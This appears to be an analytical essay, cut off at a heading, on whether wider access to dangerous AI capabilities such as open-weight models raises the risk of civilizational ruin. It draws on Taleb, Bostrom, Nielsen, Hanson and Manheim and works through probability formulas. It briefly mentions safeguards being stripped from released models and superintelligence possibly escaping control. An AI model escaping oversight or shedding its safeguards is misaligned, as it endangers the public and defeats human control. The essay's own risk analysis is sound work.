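# Does spreading dangerous AI capabilities raise the risk of ruin? Vulnerable-world arguments and the limits of redundancy

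## The argument and the advice it opposes

Decentralization means spreading capability or control over many independent holders. Redundancy means having several units able to do the same job, so that one working unit is enough. Engineers, ecologists and writers on risk commonly recommend both as protection against catastrophe, because a system of many small units can survive individual failures if the units fail separately. Vulnerable-world arguments concern technologies for which following this advice would increase the risk. They take their name from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make civilizational devastation extremely likely under present levels of policing and global governance. If one person with a certain technology can cause mass harm, each additional person who gets it adds another chance of disaster, so distributing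 it widely makes everyone less safe.

Artificial intelligence has made the disagreement practical, because companies that train a capable model must decide who may use it and on what terms. Some release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Nobody can recall the parameters once they are published. Supporters of wide access argue that having many independent holders provides resilience, while opponents expect a few of those holders to be murderous.

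### Ruin and repeated risk

Ruin is a loss from which no recovery is possible. In probability theory, it is an absorbing state, one that a process can enter but never leave. An extinct species does not return, and a gambler who has lost all his money cannot win it back because he has nothing left to bet.

Small risks of ruin accumulate. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the probability of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Read, Douady and colleagues (2014) use the example of a one-in-ten-thousand risk. At that rate, the chance of ruin is about 9.5 percent after 1,000 exposures, 50 percent after roughly 6,900, and 63 percent after 10,000. Someone who accepts the risk once because it is tiny has the same reason to accept it the next time. Taleb and colleagues conclude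 that policy makers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

This claim goes further than the arithmetic supports. The chance of ruin approaches one only if the risk per exposure stays above some floor, or at least falls slowly. If the risk starts at one in ten thousand and halves with every exposure, for example, the total chance of ruin never exceeds two in ten thousand, even over an endless series. Much of the dispute about spreading AI is about whether anything would bring the risk down.

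Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the former options trader who led the 2014 paper, gives a casino example in his technical book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). If a hundred people go gambling and the 28th goes broke, the 29th can still play, and the average over all hundred is a fair estimate of the casino's edge. But if one person gambles for a hundred days and goes broke on day 28, there is no day 29, so the average over the hundred people is a poor guide to his own prospects. Taleb therefore proposes judging a risk by how much repeated exposure shortens the life expectancy of whatever is supposed to survive. With a constant yearly risk *p*, that expectancy is 1/*p* years, so a rise in risk from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand cuts it from 10,000 years to 1,000.

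In the casino example, advocates of decentralization see the holders of a technology as the hundred gamblers, any of whom may go broke while the rest carry on. On the vulnerable-world view, civilization is the single gambler, and each holder is one of the hundred days on which it could go broke.

### Local and systemic harm

Which of these descriptions fits depends on how far the harm from one failure spreads. Taleb and his co-authors wrote their paper to settle when a policy maker should refuse a risk outright instead of weighing costs against benefits. They rely on two distinctions. The first is between local harm, which stays roughly where it began, and systemic harm, which spreads through the whole system. The second is between quantities with thin tails and those with fat tails. A quantity has thin tails if no single case can dominate the total, as with human weight, since nobody weighs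 more than ten average adults. It has fat tails if one case can outweigh the rest, as with wealth, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion combined.

Interdependence links the two distinctions. Failures tend to average out if they happen independently, but not if they trigger one another. The paper's example is the crash of 2008, when financial firms had become so entangled that one shock spread through all of them. The two decades of calm before the crash had reassured everyone who judged by past data.

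Taleb and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an action, and demand near-certainty that it is safe, only when the potential harm is both systemic and fat-tailed. They recommend ordinary risk management for everything else. That includes small-scale nuclear energy, since an accident can be terrible and still stay local. They apply the stricter standard to genetically modified crops, on the grounds that these spread and interbreed beyond anyone's control. Their verdict on crops drew criticism, and NECSI, the complex-systems institute that hosts a summary of the paper, lists their published reply to one reviewer. A reader can reject that verdict and still accept the distinctions they draw between kinds of risk.

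The paper's main worked examples are crops and reactors, but Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues say on their project page that the principle is not limited to transgenic organisms. Like their crops, an open-weight model cannot be recalled after release, but this does not by itself make the harm systemic. The principle applies only if the damage itself spreads, and copies of a model can be everywhere while the damage anyone does with a copy stays small and local, as with most fraud.

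The case against wide access is better made without the paper's claim that ruin does infinite harm. The paper argues that ruin lasts forever, so any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. But restricting a technology may also carry some small chance of irreversible loss, for instance through a tyranny that nobody can ever remove. Both policies then have infinite expected harm, and comparing them gives no answer. It makes more sense to ask which policy makes ruin less likely.

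### The case for many small units

Taleb is also one of the best-known advocates of decentralization, and his version of the advice is the strongest. He begins with the idea that spare capacity is insurance. In a New Statesman (2010) extract from the postscript to his book *The Black Swan*, he notes that people have two lungs and two kidneys, each with more capacity than they ordinarily need. He argues that an economist bent on efficiency would remove the surplus and have everyone share a central kidney, which would make the first accident fatal.

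Size matters for a related reason. Shooting an elephant hardly disturbs an ecosystem, Taleb writes in the same extract, whereas the failure of a single bank, Lehman Brothers, brought down the financial edifice in 2008. Underneath the comparison lies a point about how harm scales. A fall of ten meters injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall of one meter. Write *h*(*x*) for the harm from a shock of size *x*. If *h* is convex (it curves upward) and *h*(0) = 0, then *n* separate shocks of size *x*/*n* together do no more harm than one shock of size *x*:

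*n* · *h*(*x*/*n*) ≤ *h*(*x*)

In a hypothetical case where harm equals the square of a shock's size, one shock of size 10 does 100 units of harm, while ten shocks of size 1 do 10 units in total. Splitting the large exposure into small ones therefore removes 90% of the harm. This works only if the shocks are separate and the system recovers between them, so the 2014 paper advises cutting total exposure where the sources of risk are correlated.

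Central control has the opposite effect. Taleb and Gregory Treverton argued in *Foreign Affairs*, in a passage excerpted in The Dish's *Don't Get Caught In The Middle* (2014), that centralization smooths out ordinary deviations but makes the remaining ones much worse, so turmoil is rarer but more severe. Taleb's usual comparison is with forest fires. When rangers put out every small blaze, the fuel that frequent, light fires would have burned builds up until a fire comes that they cannot stop.

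People can also learn from small failures. In an essay adapted from his book *Antifragile* and reprinted by Farnam Street as *Five Rules to help you Learn to Love Volatility*, Taleb contrasts airlines with banks. Investigators find and remove the cause of every plane crash, so each crash makes the next flight safer, whereas each bank failure weakens the other banks. Restaurants are like airlines in this respect, because the closure of many restaurants leads to better food for diners.

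This case is hard to answer because it requires so little foresight. Taleb told Kemp (2014), in *Risk and Robustness*, that there is no point in predicting which truck will bring down a weak bridge when one could build a stronger bridge. An authority that restricts a technology has to decide in advance which capabilities are dangerous and whom to trust with them, and it may get both wrong. A society of many small units can survive its mistakes without knowing either.

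Applied to AI, the advice is to have many models, many developers and open access. If the whole world relied on one company's model, a single flaw in it would appear everywhere at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several supposedly independent units together. Models from different developers would be less likely to fail in the same way at the same time. Outsiders with a copy of a model can find and repair its faults, and no single firm or government can cut off everyone's access or turn the system against its users.

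Some people who fear an AI catastrophe also reason this way. Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, puts the chance of catastrophe at fifty percent, but he told the podcast host Shapira that giving everyone "universal AI" would probably improve the odds of survival. In the same interview, he observed that a well-known hacker strips the safeguards from new models within seconds. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because if safeguards are that easy to remove, giving everyone AI also gives them access to whatever the safeguards were blocking.

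People who borrow Taleb's advice often drop a condition he attaches to it. In the *Antifragile* essay, he writes that trial and error works only while the potential harm from an error stays small. The 2014 paper has a similar condition, that local failure supplies information for improvement but global failure does not. His exceptions follow from this condition. He wants armies centralized, and he told Kemp that terrorists cannot do harm on the scale of Stalin or Mao unless they get hold of a dirty bomb. (A dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosive, is poorly suited to killing millions, but his reasoning does not depend on that example.) One of his rules for a robust society is not to give children sticks of dynamite, by which he means complex financial products. Someone can therefore accept everything Taleb says about kidneys and airlines and still oppose handing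 out a technology if the harm from its misuse would not stay small.

His work does not simply favor restriction either. The 2014 paper advises removing the source of a threat and warns against adding new controls to contain it, since those controls may create systemic risks of their own. Refusing to publish a dangerous model fits that advice much better than setting up a worldwide system for policing computers.

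### The five premises

The opposing argument needs five premises:

1. Some AI capability lets an individual or small group cause mass harm.
2. A few of those who get the capability would use it that way.
3. Defense does not cancel the harm.
4. Wider access adds more dangerous holders than it adds protection.
5. The loss cannot be undone, so there is no learning from it.

The argument's conclusion is that, past some level of capability, having more holders raises the chance of ruin. A holder is a person or group that can use the capability without anyone else's permission.

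Premises 3 and 4 are similar, but premise 3 can be true while premise 4 is false. Premise 3 is about the risk that remains after defenders have done their best at a given level of access. Premise 4 is about how that risk changes when access widens. Defense might be imperfect and still improve with every release, because most of the new holders are honest and some of them build protections. In that case premise 4 would be false and the conclusion would not follow. Premise 4 also compares people with protection, so it needs a common measure. The sensible reading is that the new dangerous holders add more to the probability of ruin than the new protection takes away. That protection has to include protection against whoever would otherwise hold the capability alone, or the argument counts the dangers of spreading the capability but not those of leaving it with one holder.

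There is also a gap between premises 1 and 5. An attack that killed a million people would be mass harm, but the survivors could rebuild, and they could investigate and change the rules, much as investigators do after an air crash. Evidence that AI could help someone commit such an attack therefore supports premise 1 but does not settle premise 5. Someone might reasonably want to restrict access on the basis of the first four premises alone, to prevent an appalling but survivable disaster. However, the appeal to ruin adds nothing to that position, so the harms and benefits of restriction would have to be weighed in the ordinary way.

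### Benefits, oversight and raw capability

"Spreading AI" can mean three different things, and the argument is about only one of them.

Spreading AI can mean spreading its benefits, such as a diagnosis for a patient in a district with no specialist, or cheaper software for a small firm. It can mean spreading oversight, by giving courts, regulators, independent researchers and the public the power to inspect, test, object to and stop a system. Or it can mean spreading raw capability, so that more people can do the dangerous thing without anyone's permission. Nuclear technology shows that the first two can be spread without the third. Millions of households use electricity from reactors, and international inspectors visit the plants, yet hardly anyone wants weapons-grade uranium to be sold freely.

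None of the five premises counts against spreading the benefits or the oversight. Someone who uses a model through a company's website can have most of its benefits while the company refuses dangerous requests and closes the accounts of people who keep making them. That user is not a holder of the withheld capability as long as the refusals work, but if anyone can talk the model out of them, everyone with an account is a holder.

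An open-weight release spreads all three at once, which is one reason its defenders and critics often fail to address each other's points. Defenders point to the benefits and the added scrutiny, while critics point to the capability, and all of these are real. Separating the three takes deliberate work and is never fully possible. For example, a researcher who wants to check a developer's claims about a model may need access to the model with its safeguards off, in which case adding an overseer also adds someone who holds the dangerous capability.

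## Bostrom's vulnerable world

The case against spreading raw capability rests largely on one paper, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Others had voiced the worry earlier, including the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in *Wired* in 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. Bostrom added a set of definitions. They need some care, because a world can be vulnerable in his sense without facing ruin, and for reasons unrelated to how many actors hold a dangerous capability.

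### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put a ball back once it is out. White balls are beneficial inventions and gray ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls, none of them black so far, and Bostrom credits luck rather than wise policy.

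Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example of humanity's luck so far. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know how hard a bomb would be to make. It turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and any inventive science student could eventually have worked it out. In the optimistic scenario, governments might then have closed physics departments, confiscated glass and batteries, and executed people on the spot for owning them. In the pessimistic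 scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

The device is fictional, but energy would not be an obstacle to building it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) estimates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost on the order of $50,000 if bought as electricity. Nuclear bombs are hard to make because fissile material is scarce, and nobody in 1933 could have deduced that scarcity by reasoning alone.

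In terms of the urn, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that there is at least one black ball in it, and that continued invention will end in devastation unless civilization moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

1. *Limited preventive policing.* States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a forbidden act virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
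2. *Limited global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
3. *Diverse motivations.* Many people and states pursue money, power, status and comfort. A few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts more than a decade. Fifteen percent of the population is about 1.2 billion people today, and is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by 15 percent or less, and the economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

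Bostrom sets the bar for his main hypothesis below extinction, though he defines a separate version that requires it. He wanted to know when the danger would be bad enough to justify drastic policies, and people would accept a good deal of surveillance to prevent much less than extinction. The lower bar makes the hypothesis harder to use in an argument about ruin. A world that had lost 15 percent of its people could recover, so the hypothesis could be true while the fifth premise, that the loss cannot be undone, was false. The glass-and-metal story suggests why recovery might fail. Survivors would remember or rediscover how to make the bomb, so the danger would return as soon as they could again make sheet glass and generate electricity, and a disaster that recurred whenever people rebuilt would be close to an irreversible one.

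Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but adds that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### How easy and how destructive

The glass-and-metal bomb, which Bostrom calls "easy nukes", illustrates a Type-1 vulnerability. This kind of vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, actors in the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. Ease of use and destructiveness are both matters of degree, and Bostrom varies them to find where the vulnerability begins.

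The world would certainly be vulnerable if anyone could make a portable hydrogen bomb at home in an afternoon. It might not be vulnerable under "moderately easy nukes", where five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Well-funded terrorists would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. The world would be vulnerable under "moderately easy bio-doom", where the same effort produces a germ that can kill billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years, since only one group would have to succeed. He names two groups that tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda.

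The second and third cases differ only in how much harm one success does. The more destructive a single act is, the harder it can be to carry out and still endanger civilization. Dividing the 1.2 billion deaths at Bostrom's threshold by the deaths per attack gives a rough count of the successes needed. For example, attacks that killed a million people each would have to succeed about 1,200 times, attacks that killed 100 million each would have to succeed 12 times, and an attack that killed two billion would have to succeed once. Twelve hundred successes are plausible only if the act is easy enough for a great many people to do. The attackers need not cooperate or even know of one another. No single person in the easy-nukes world could destroy civilization, but Bostrom thinks hundreds of people would each destroy a city out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity.

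A capability can therefore be both dangerous and universal without creating a Type-1 vulnerability. Nearly every household has matches, and arsonists kill people every year, but their fires together do not devastate civilization.

### Vulnerabilities that do not turn on the number of holders

Bostrom describes three other types of vulnerability. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have strong incentives to do it. His example is a cold war in which missile submarines are easy to track, so a surprise attack could destroy the enemy's whole arsenal. Each side would know that whoever struck first would survive, so fear alone could lead to war between just two governments, even if neither wanted to destroy civilization.

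A Type-2b vulnerability arises when very many people each do a little damage. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm it by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius. The number of people matters here in a sense, because one driver alone would do almost no harm. But no driver could devastate anything, and people drive for everyday convenience. The climate would hardly change if a few people evaded the rules on emissions, whereas under a Type-1 vulnerability a few evaders could cause the devastation themselves.

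Type 0 is accidental devastation, in which a single well-meaning user of a technology is enough to cause catastrophe. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute. During the Second World War, other scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Had that calculation been the wrong one, the first nuclear test would have ended life on Earth. Bostrom prefers the example of a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter, because fear of a German bomb might have driven the wartime scientists to run a known risk.

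Leaving a technology with a few governments or companies therefore deals with only one of the four types. It may be the right answer to Type 1, but it does not remove the incentives that drive a Type-2a race or the hidden flaw in a Type-0 experiment.

### Why milder measures fall short

Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual, perhaps through much better psychiatric care, would more plausibly cut Type-1 risk by 5 or 10 percent than by half, because nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. If a new technology let an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it roughly equally likely that the true figure would be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed for devastation is just as uncertain. Halving the residual helps only if that number is larger than the new residual and no larger than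 the old one.

A short calculation reproduces his figures. Suppose the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere in a range of *d* powers of ten, with each power equally likely, and that the present residual sits at the top of the range. Halving the residual then prevents devastation only if the number needed lies in the top factor of two. The probability of that is

log₁₀ 2 / *d* ≈ 0.3 / *d*

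The reduction is 10 percent for a range of three powers of ten, from one attacker to a thousand, and 5 percent for a range of six.

Bostrom's reasoning about motives also applies to access. If murderous people are spread evenly among the holders of a technology, halving the number of holders halves the number of murderous holders and reduces the risk just as little. In the three-power range, cutting the number of holders to a hundredth would remove two-thirds of the risk. On this view, mild restrictions on a technology that millions of people already have are hardly worthwhile. Supporters of open release can also use this argument, because one more release that only doubles an already large number of holders would add little risk.

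The calculation does not apply to a capability that very few people have. If the expected number of attackers is well below one, halving the number of holders roughly halves the chance that there is any attacker. Bostrom makes a similar exception for a technology's first years, when using it still requires special equipment and training. If only the staff of certain laboratories could use it, screening applicants would noticeably reduce the risk and gain time for other measures.

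Bostrom also finds that each of the standard defenses fails in some cases. Deterrence depends on people caring what happens to them, so even certain capture would not deter the apocalyptic residual. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. Controlling materials has worked fairly well for real nuclear weapons, because uranium and plutonium are hard to produce, but it would be hopeless against a weapon made of glass, metal and batteries.

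Secrecy fails when someone else makes the same discovery. In AI, this would happen if a second developer trained an equally capable model and published it. Secrecy can also backfire, as when a public dispute over whether to publish certain bird flu experiments drew more attention to them than quiet publication would have. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best. Still, if a technology carries a serious risk every month until defenses exist, delaying it by even one month avoids some of that risk.

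The only general remedies Bostrom finds are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance, and he says he leaves out nearly all of the arguments against them.

### Recipes for ruin and the two roles of AI

Bostrom's hypothesis covers technologies of any cost, including ones that only a superpower could afford, while Nielsen has concentrated on cheap ones. In 2023 he introduced the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, easily executed and immensely destructive recipes that are nearly impossible to govern, and that could end humanity or at least do catastrophic, world-changing damage. In a postscript to *ASI existential risk* (2025), he acknowledges that his version of the hypothesis is more extreme than Bostrom's. In Bostrom's terms, a recipe for ruin is a Type-1 vulnerability that is very easy to carry out and very destructive.

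One way AI can enter this picture is as the dangerous technology itself. Bostrom touches on this in a footnote about a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. He classes this as Type 2a, so the danger doesn't come from the number of people with access. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen describes superintelligence as a kind of recipe for ruin, since it might escape control and destroy humanity. He had conceded in 2025 that the label fits awkwardly at first, because the first such system would probably be enormously expensive. But he expects cheap ones to follow, and then the number of holders would matter a great deal.

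AI can also help people find or use some other dangerous technology, which is what worries Nielsen most. He argues that superintelligence would speed up science in general and might quickly uncover recipes for such technologies that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find or never found. He doubts that developers could build systems that discover only helpful truths. Quantum mechanics led to modern semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and he sees no way to have had the benefits without the knowledge behind the weapons.

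Finding a recipe and simplifying one have different consequences for policy. If an AI system finds a recipe that is easy to follow, one user can publish it and others can then use it without the AI, so restricting access would have to prevent the first discovery. If the recipe is already known but takes rare skill, each attacker needs the system's help, so each person denied access to the system is one fewer potential attacker.

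The Aum Shinrikyo cult shows why skill matters. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, many of them educated and some with scientific training, and its leaders were trying to bring about an apocalypse. Its several chemical and biological attacks injured thousands of people but killed far fewer than the cult had hoped. Nielsen fears that AI would increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence". According to Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that most lone attackers are disturbed and unskilled, so they may gain the most from AI that makes mass killing easier.

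Nielsen sees both benefits and dangers in open access. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he accepts that open-source AI may spread power more fairly in the short term, but argues that the long-term problem is humans having too much power, which wider access makes worse. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, he "somewhat reluctantly" supports open-source frontier models, partly because outsiders can test them harder and more transparently. The two positions are compatible if today's models are still far from supplying recipes for ruin.

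### A friendly world?

Nielsen calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. He defines it as the claim that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. This is stronger than a denial of Bostrom's hypothesis, so both could be false. For instance, there might be a fair chance of a technology that brings civilization down without making its fall nearly inevitable. Nielsen says he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life, and he suspects many technologists still do without having argued for it.

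One argument for a friendly world is that if cheap, simple means of destruction existed, someone or something would have stumbled on them by now. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance. A person who understands the underlying science can go straight to the dangerous ones instead of searching at random.

To show how a danger could stay hidden, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains thinly coated in inert oxide. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary ones. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and keep burning with the oxygen released. Someone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the sand, and the fire would spread across the planet. The inhabitants would find this idea absurd until they understood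 the chemistry, and after that anyone could do it. Nielsen has made only basic checks on the chemistry, so the example illustrates a vulnerable world but isn't evidence that Earth is one.

Fire is a real example of a tiny input causing large damage, and it supports both sides of the argument. Anyone can start a fire for nothing. Nielsen cites an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection and lost $55 billion to fire, together about 1.9 percent of its GDP. So a society can live with a destructive power that every adult holds, but it has to spend heavily on protection, and its building codes and fire brigades took centuries to develop.

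In 2026 Nielsen proposed asking how vulnerable the world is at a given time, rather than whether it is vulnerable. The answer changes with technology and institutions. This is an improvement, because it allows evidence short of a catastrophe to count. It also raises the question of whether vulnerability has been rising.

### The missing data series

The economist Robin Hanson raised that question in a blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), after Bostrom circulated an early version of the paper. Many people in technology were saying that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. Hanson was skeptical and had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

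In support, he also cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also cited Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory. Lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

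Hanson also thought that extreme, improbable scenarios might be poor guides to policy, because people can invent them to argue either for or against more government. He compared this to the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law.

The best reply to the lack of data is the magnesium planet, where a historian could plot the damage done by individuals over thousands of years and find a flat line right up to the first fire. Bostrom's hypothesis predicts a black ball at some point, but not a gradual rise in damage beforehand. However, if no past record can count against the hypothesis, none can support it either, and Nielsen admits that it is not testable in the usual way. Hanson asked for measurements, and Nielsen's later comparison offers only judgments about three dates. He writes that the great powers could not threaten human extinction in 1900, that they plausibly could by 1960 at vast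 expense, and that by 2026 bioengineering had put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors.

Sandberg's remark about support teams suggests a better answer. If small groups have lacked heavy weapons because those weapons need many skilled people, then the flat record depends on skilled labor being scarce, and AI that does the team's work would remove that limit. Hanson was writing in 2018, before AI could do much skilled technical work, so the record up to then is a poor guide to what follows. The objection still counts against anyone who says that history already shows small groups becoming steadily more destructive. Tests of AI are better evidence than the history of weapons for judging whether AI will make small groups more destructive.

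### A world that breaks without an attacker

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), the risk analyst David Manheim describes how civilization could collapse from the accumulated effects of its inventions, even if all of them were white or gray balls and none were black. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the systems people depend on will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes practically certain.

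The basic mechanism is dependence. If a system needs all of its *N* components, and component *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the whole fails with probability

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ), with *n* = *N*

A system of 100 essential components, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, has a 63 percent chance of failing that year. Farms once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from the neighbors. Manheim points out that they now rely on satellites, computer chips, remote servers and inventory software, which may fail on all farms at once. They cannot easily go back, because the old equipment has been scrapped and the people who knew how to use it have retired.

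Dependence is also often invisible. Carmakers that had tried to protect their supply chains discovered after the 2011 tsunami in Japan that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which the disaster had shut down. Manheim argues that no company has enough reason to prevent such failures, since it can lose no more than its own value while the damage to everyone else may be far greater. Moderate precautions can even make matters worse, because they make failures rarer, which allows systems to grow more complex before the next one.

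Manheim lists three assumptions that his argument depends on. At least one critical system, such as food or transport, must keep trading resilience for efficiency, growth must not make resources so abundant that spare capacity costs almost nothing, and weaknesses must remain hard to find in advance. The last two seem questionable, and the best counterargument is his own example of computer networks, which are robust because engineers designed them to be. In the illustration above, one independent spare for every component would cut the yearly chance of failure from 63 percent to about 1 percent. It is therefore too strong to conclude that collapse is nearly certain, though the pigment factory shows that people do not always know where spares are missing.

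The fragile world is compatible with Bostrom's but calls for different remedies. Manheim notes that better policing would not help, because the collapse can happen without anyone wanting it. Investment in resilience would help, including the independent backups that advocates of decentralization recommend. A country can reasonably want many suppliers of things people need and few holders of things that can kill them, such as twenty pigment factories but no more than the two laboratories that officially keep smallpox virus. These goals are harder to separate with AI. A single model on which everyone relied would be a point of failure like Manheim's pigment factory, but publishing its weights as a backup would also give a copy to anyone in the apocalyptic residual who wanted one.

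## How risk grows with the number of holders

Every published copy of a dangerous model can create new holders. How much each new holder adds to the risk depends on how many holders already exist and on their aims and abilities. A short formula gives a first estimate if we assume that all holders are identical and independent. Real holders are neither, and accounting for this can change the estimate a hundredfold.

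### The basic formula

Suppose *N* people hold a capability, and each has the same small chance *q* of attempting and completing a ruinous act in a given year. If they act independently, the rule for repeated exposures to ruin applies, with each holder counting as one exposure. The chance that at least one of them causes ruin that year is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

and over *T* years, if nothing changes, it is

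1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺᵀ

To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose *q*, each holder's yearly chance of causing ruin, is one in a hundred million. With a million holders, the total risk is about 1 percent a year, or 9.5 percent over ten years. With a hundred million holders, it is 63 percent in a single year, even though *q* is the same.

While the product *qNT* is well below one, the risk almost equals that product, so doubling the number of holders roughly doubles the risk. As the product grows, each additional holder adds less risk, because ruin can happen only once. In the illustration, the first million holders add about one percentage point to the yearly risk, while another million on top of a hundred million add less than 0.4 of a point.

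Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long such civilizations last, on Earth or elsewhere. The chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)ᴱʸ, where *E* is the number of people able to end civilization and *P* is each person's yearly chance of doing so. The median survival time is about 0.69/(*EP*) years. Sotos based *E* on the number of authors in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and found a median survival of decades to centuries. The result depends just as much on *P*, which nobody has measured. With a million capable people, a *P* of one in ten million gives a median of about 7 years, and a *P* of one in a billion gives about 700 years.

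The formula assumes that one success is enough for ruin. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly suggests that one person misusing a sufficiently powerful AI system might harm everyone.

Suppose instead that devastation takes twelve successes, as it would by Bostrom's definition if each attack killed 100 million people. If the holders together would average one success before society responded, the chance of twelve successes is less than one in a billion. With ten times as many holders, it is about 30 percent. Such a capability could spread widely with almost no risk of devastation, then become very dangerous within one more tenfold increase in the number of holders.

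### Uncertainty that all holders share

Nobody knows *q*, and much of the uncertainty applies to all holders at once. For example, a step in the dangerous procedure may not work, in which case it fails for everyone. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be zero or two in a hundred million. The average is the same as before, and the yearly risk for a million holders is still about 1 percent. For a hundred million holders, it is 43 percent instead of 63. In this case the yearly risk can never pass 50 percent, however many holders there are, because there is an even chance that nobody can carry out the procedure.

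Shared uncertainty matters even more over time. If a hundred million holders get through the first year without disaster, that is strong evidence for the harmless case, and the probability of the dangerous case falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent. The risk for the second year is then about 10 percent. The basic formula would still give 63 percent for the second year, and over 99.9 percent for a decade. Compounding a yearly risk over many years is therefore least reliable when there are many holders and the same uncertainty applies to all of them.

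Differences between individual holders raise the total risk for a given average, though usually only slightly. Two holders who each independently have a 50 percent chance of causing ruin produce a total risk of 75 percent. If one has no chance of causing ruin and the other is certain to, the average is still 50 percent but the total is 100 percent.

Holders also influence one another. Bostrom expects that one attack would give other people the idea, so attacks might come in clusters. For a given average number of attacks, clustering makes it less likely that any will occur but more likely that many will. It therefore lowers the risk of ruin if one successful attack is enough to cause it, but raises the risk if it takes a dozen.

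### Who seeks access

The basic formula also treats new holders as a random sample of humanity. The philosopher Émile Torres disputes this kind of counting in *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016). In Torres's world A, nearly every citizen has access to many kinds of world-destroying weapon. In world B, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. World B would not be safer than world A if that quarter included fanatics and everyone in world A were peaceful.

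Who gets access to a dangerous capability can matter more than how many people do. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a ruinous act, and each such person has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a year. A population of 100 million would then contain 100 would-be attackers. If a random million people get access, they will include one would-be attacker on average, for a yearly risk of about 1 percent. But if all 100 are among the first million to seek access, the yearly risk is about 63 percent, and giving access to the other 99 million people adds nothing to it. Conversely, a developer that could turn away 99 of every 100 would-be attackers would reduce the risk from a million holders as much as cutting their number to 10,000 would.

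Open-weight models have no such screening, and people who want a weapon have more reason than others to go looking, though they do not always find what is there. The jihadist group ISIS held the Iraqi city of Mosul while two medical sources of radioactive cobalt were stored on the university campus. *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) recounts that ISIS did not know where the sources were and made no attempt to recover them.

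### Wanting to and being able to

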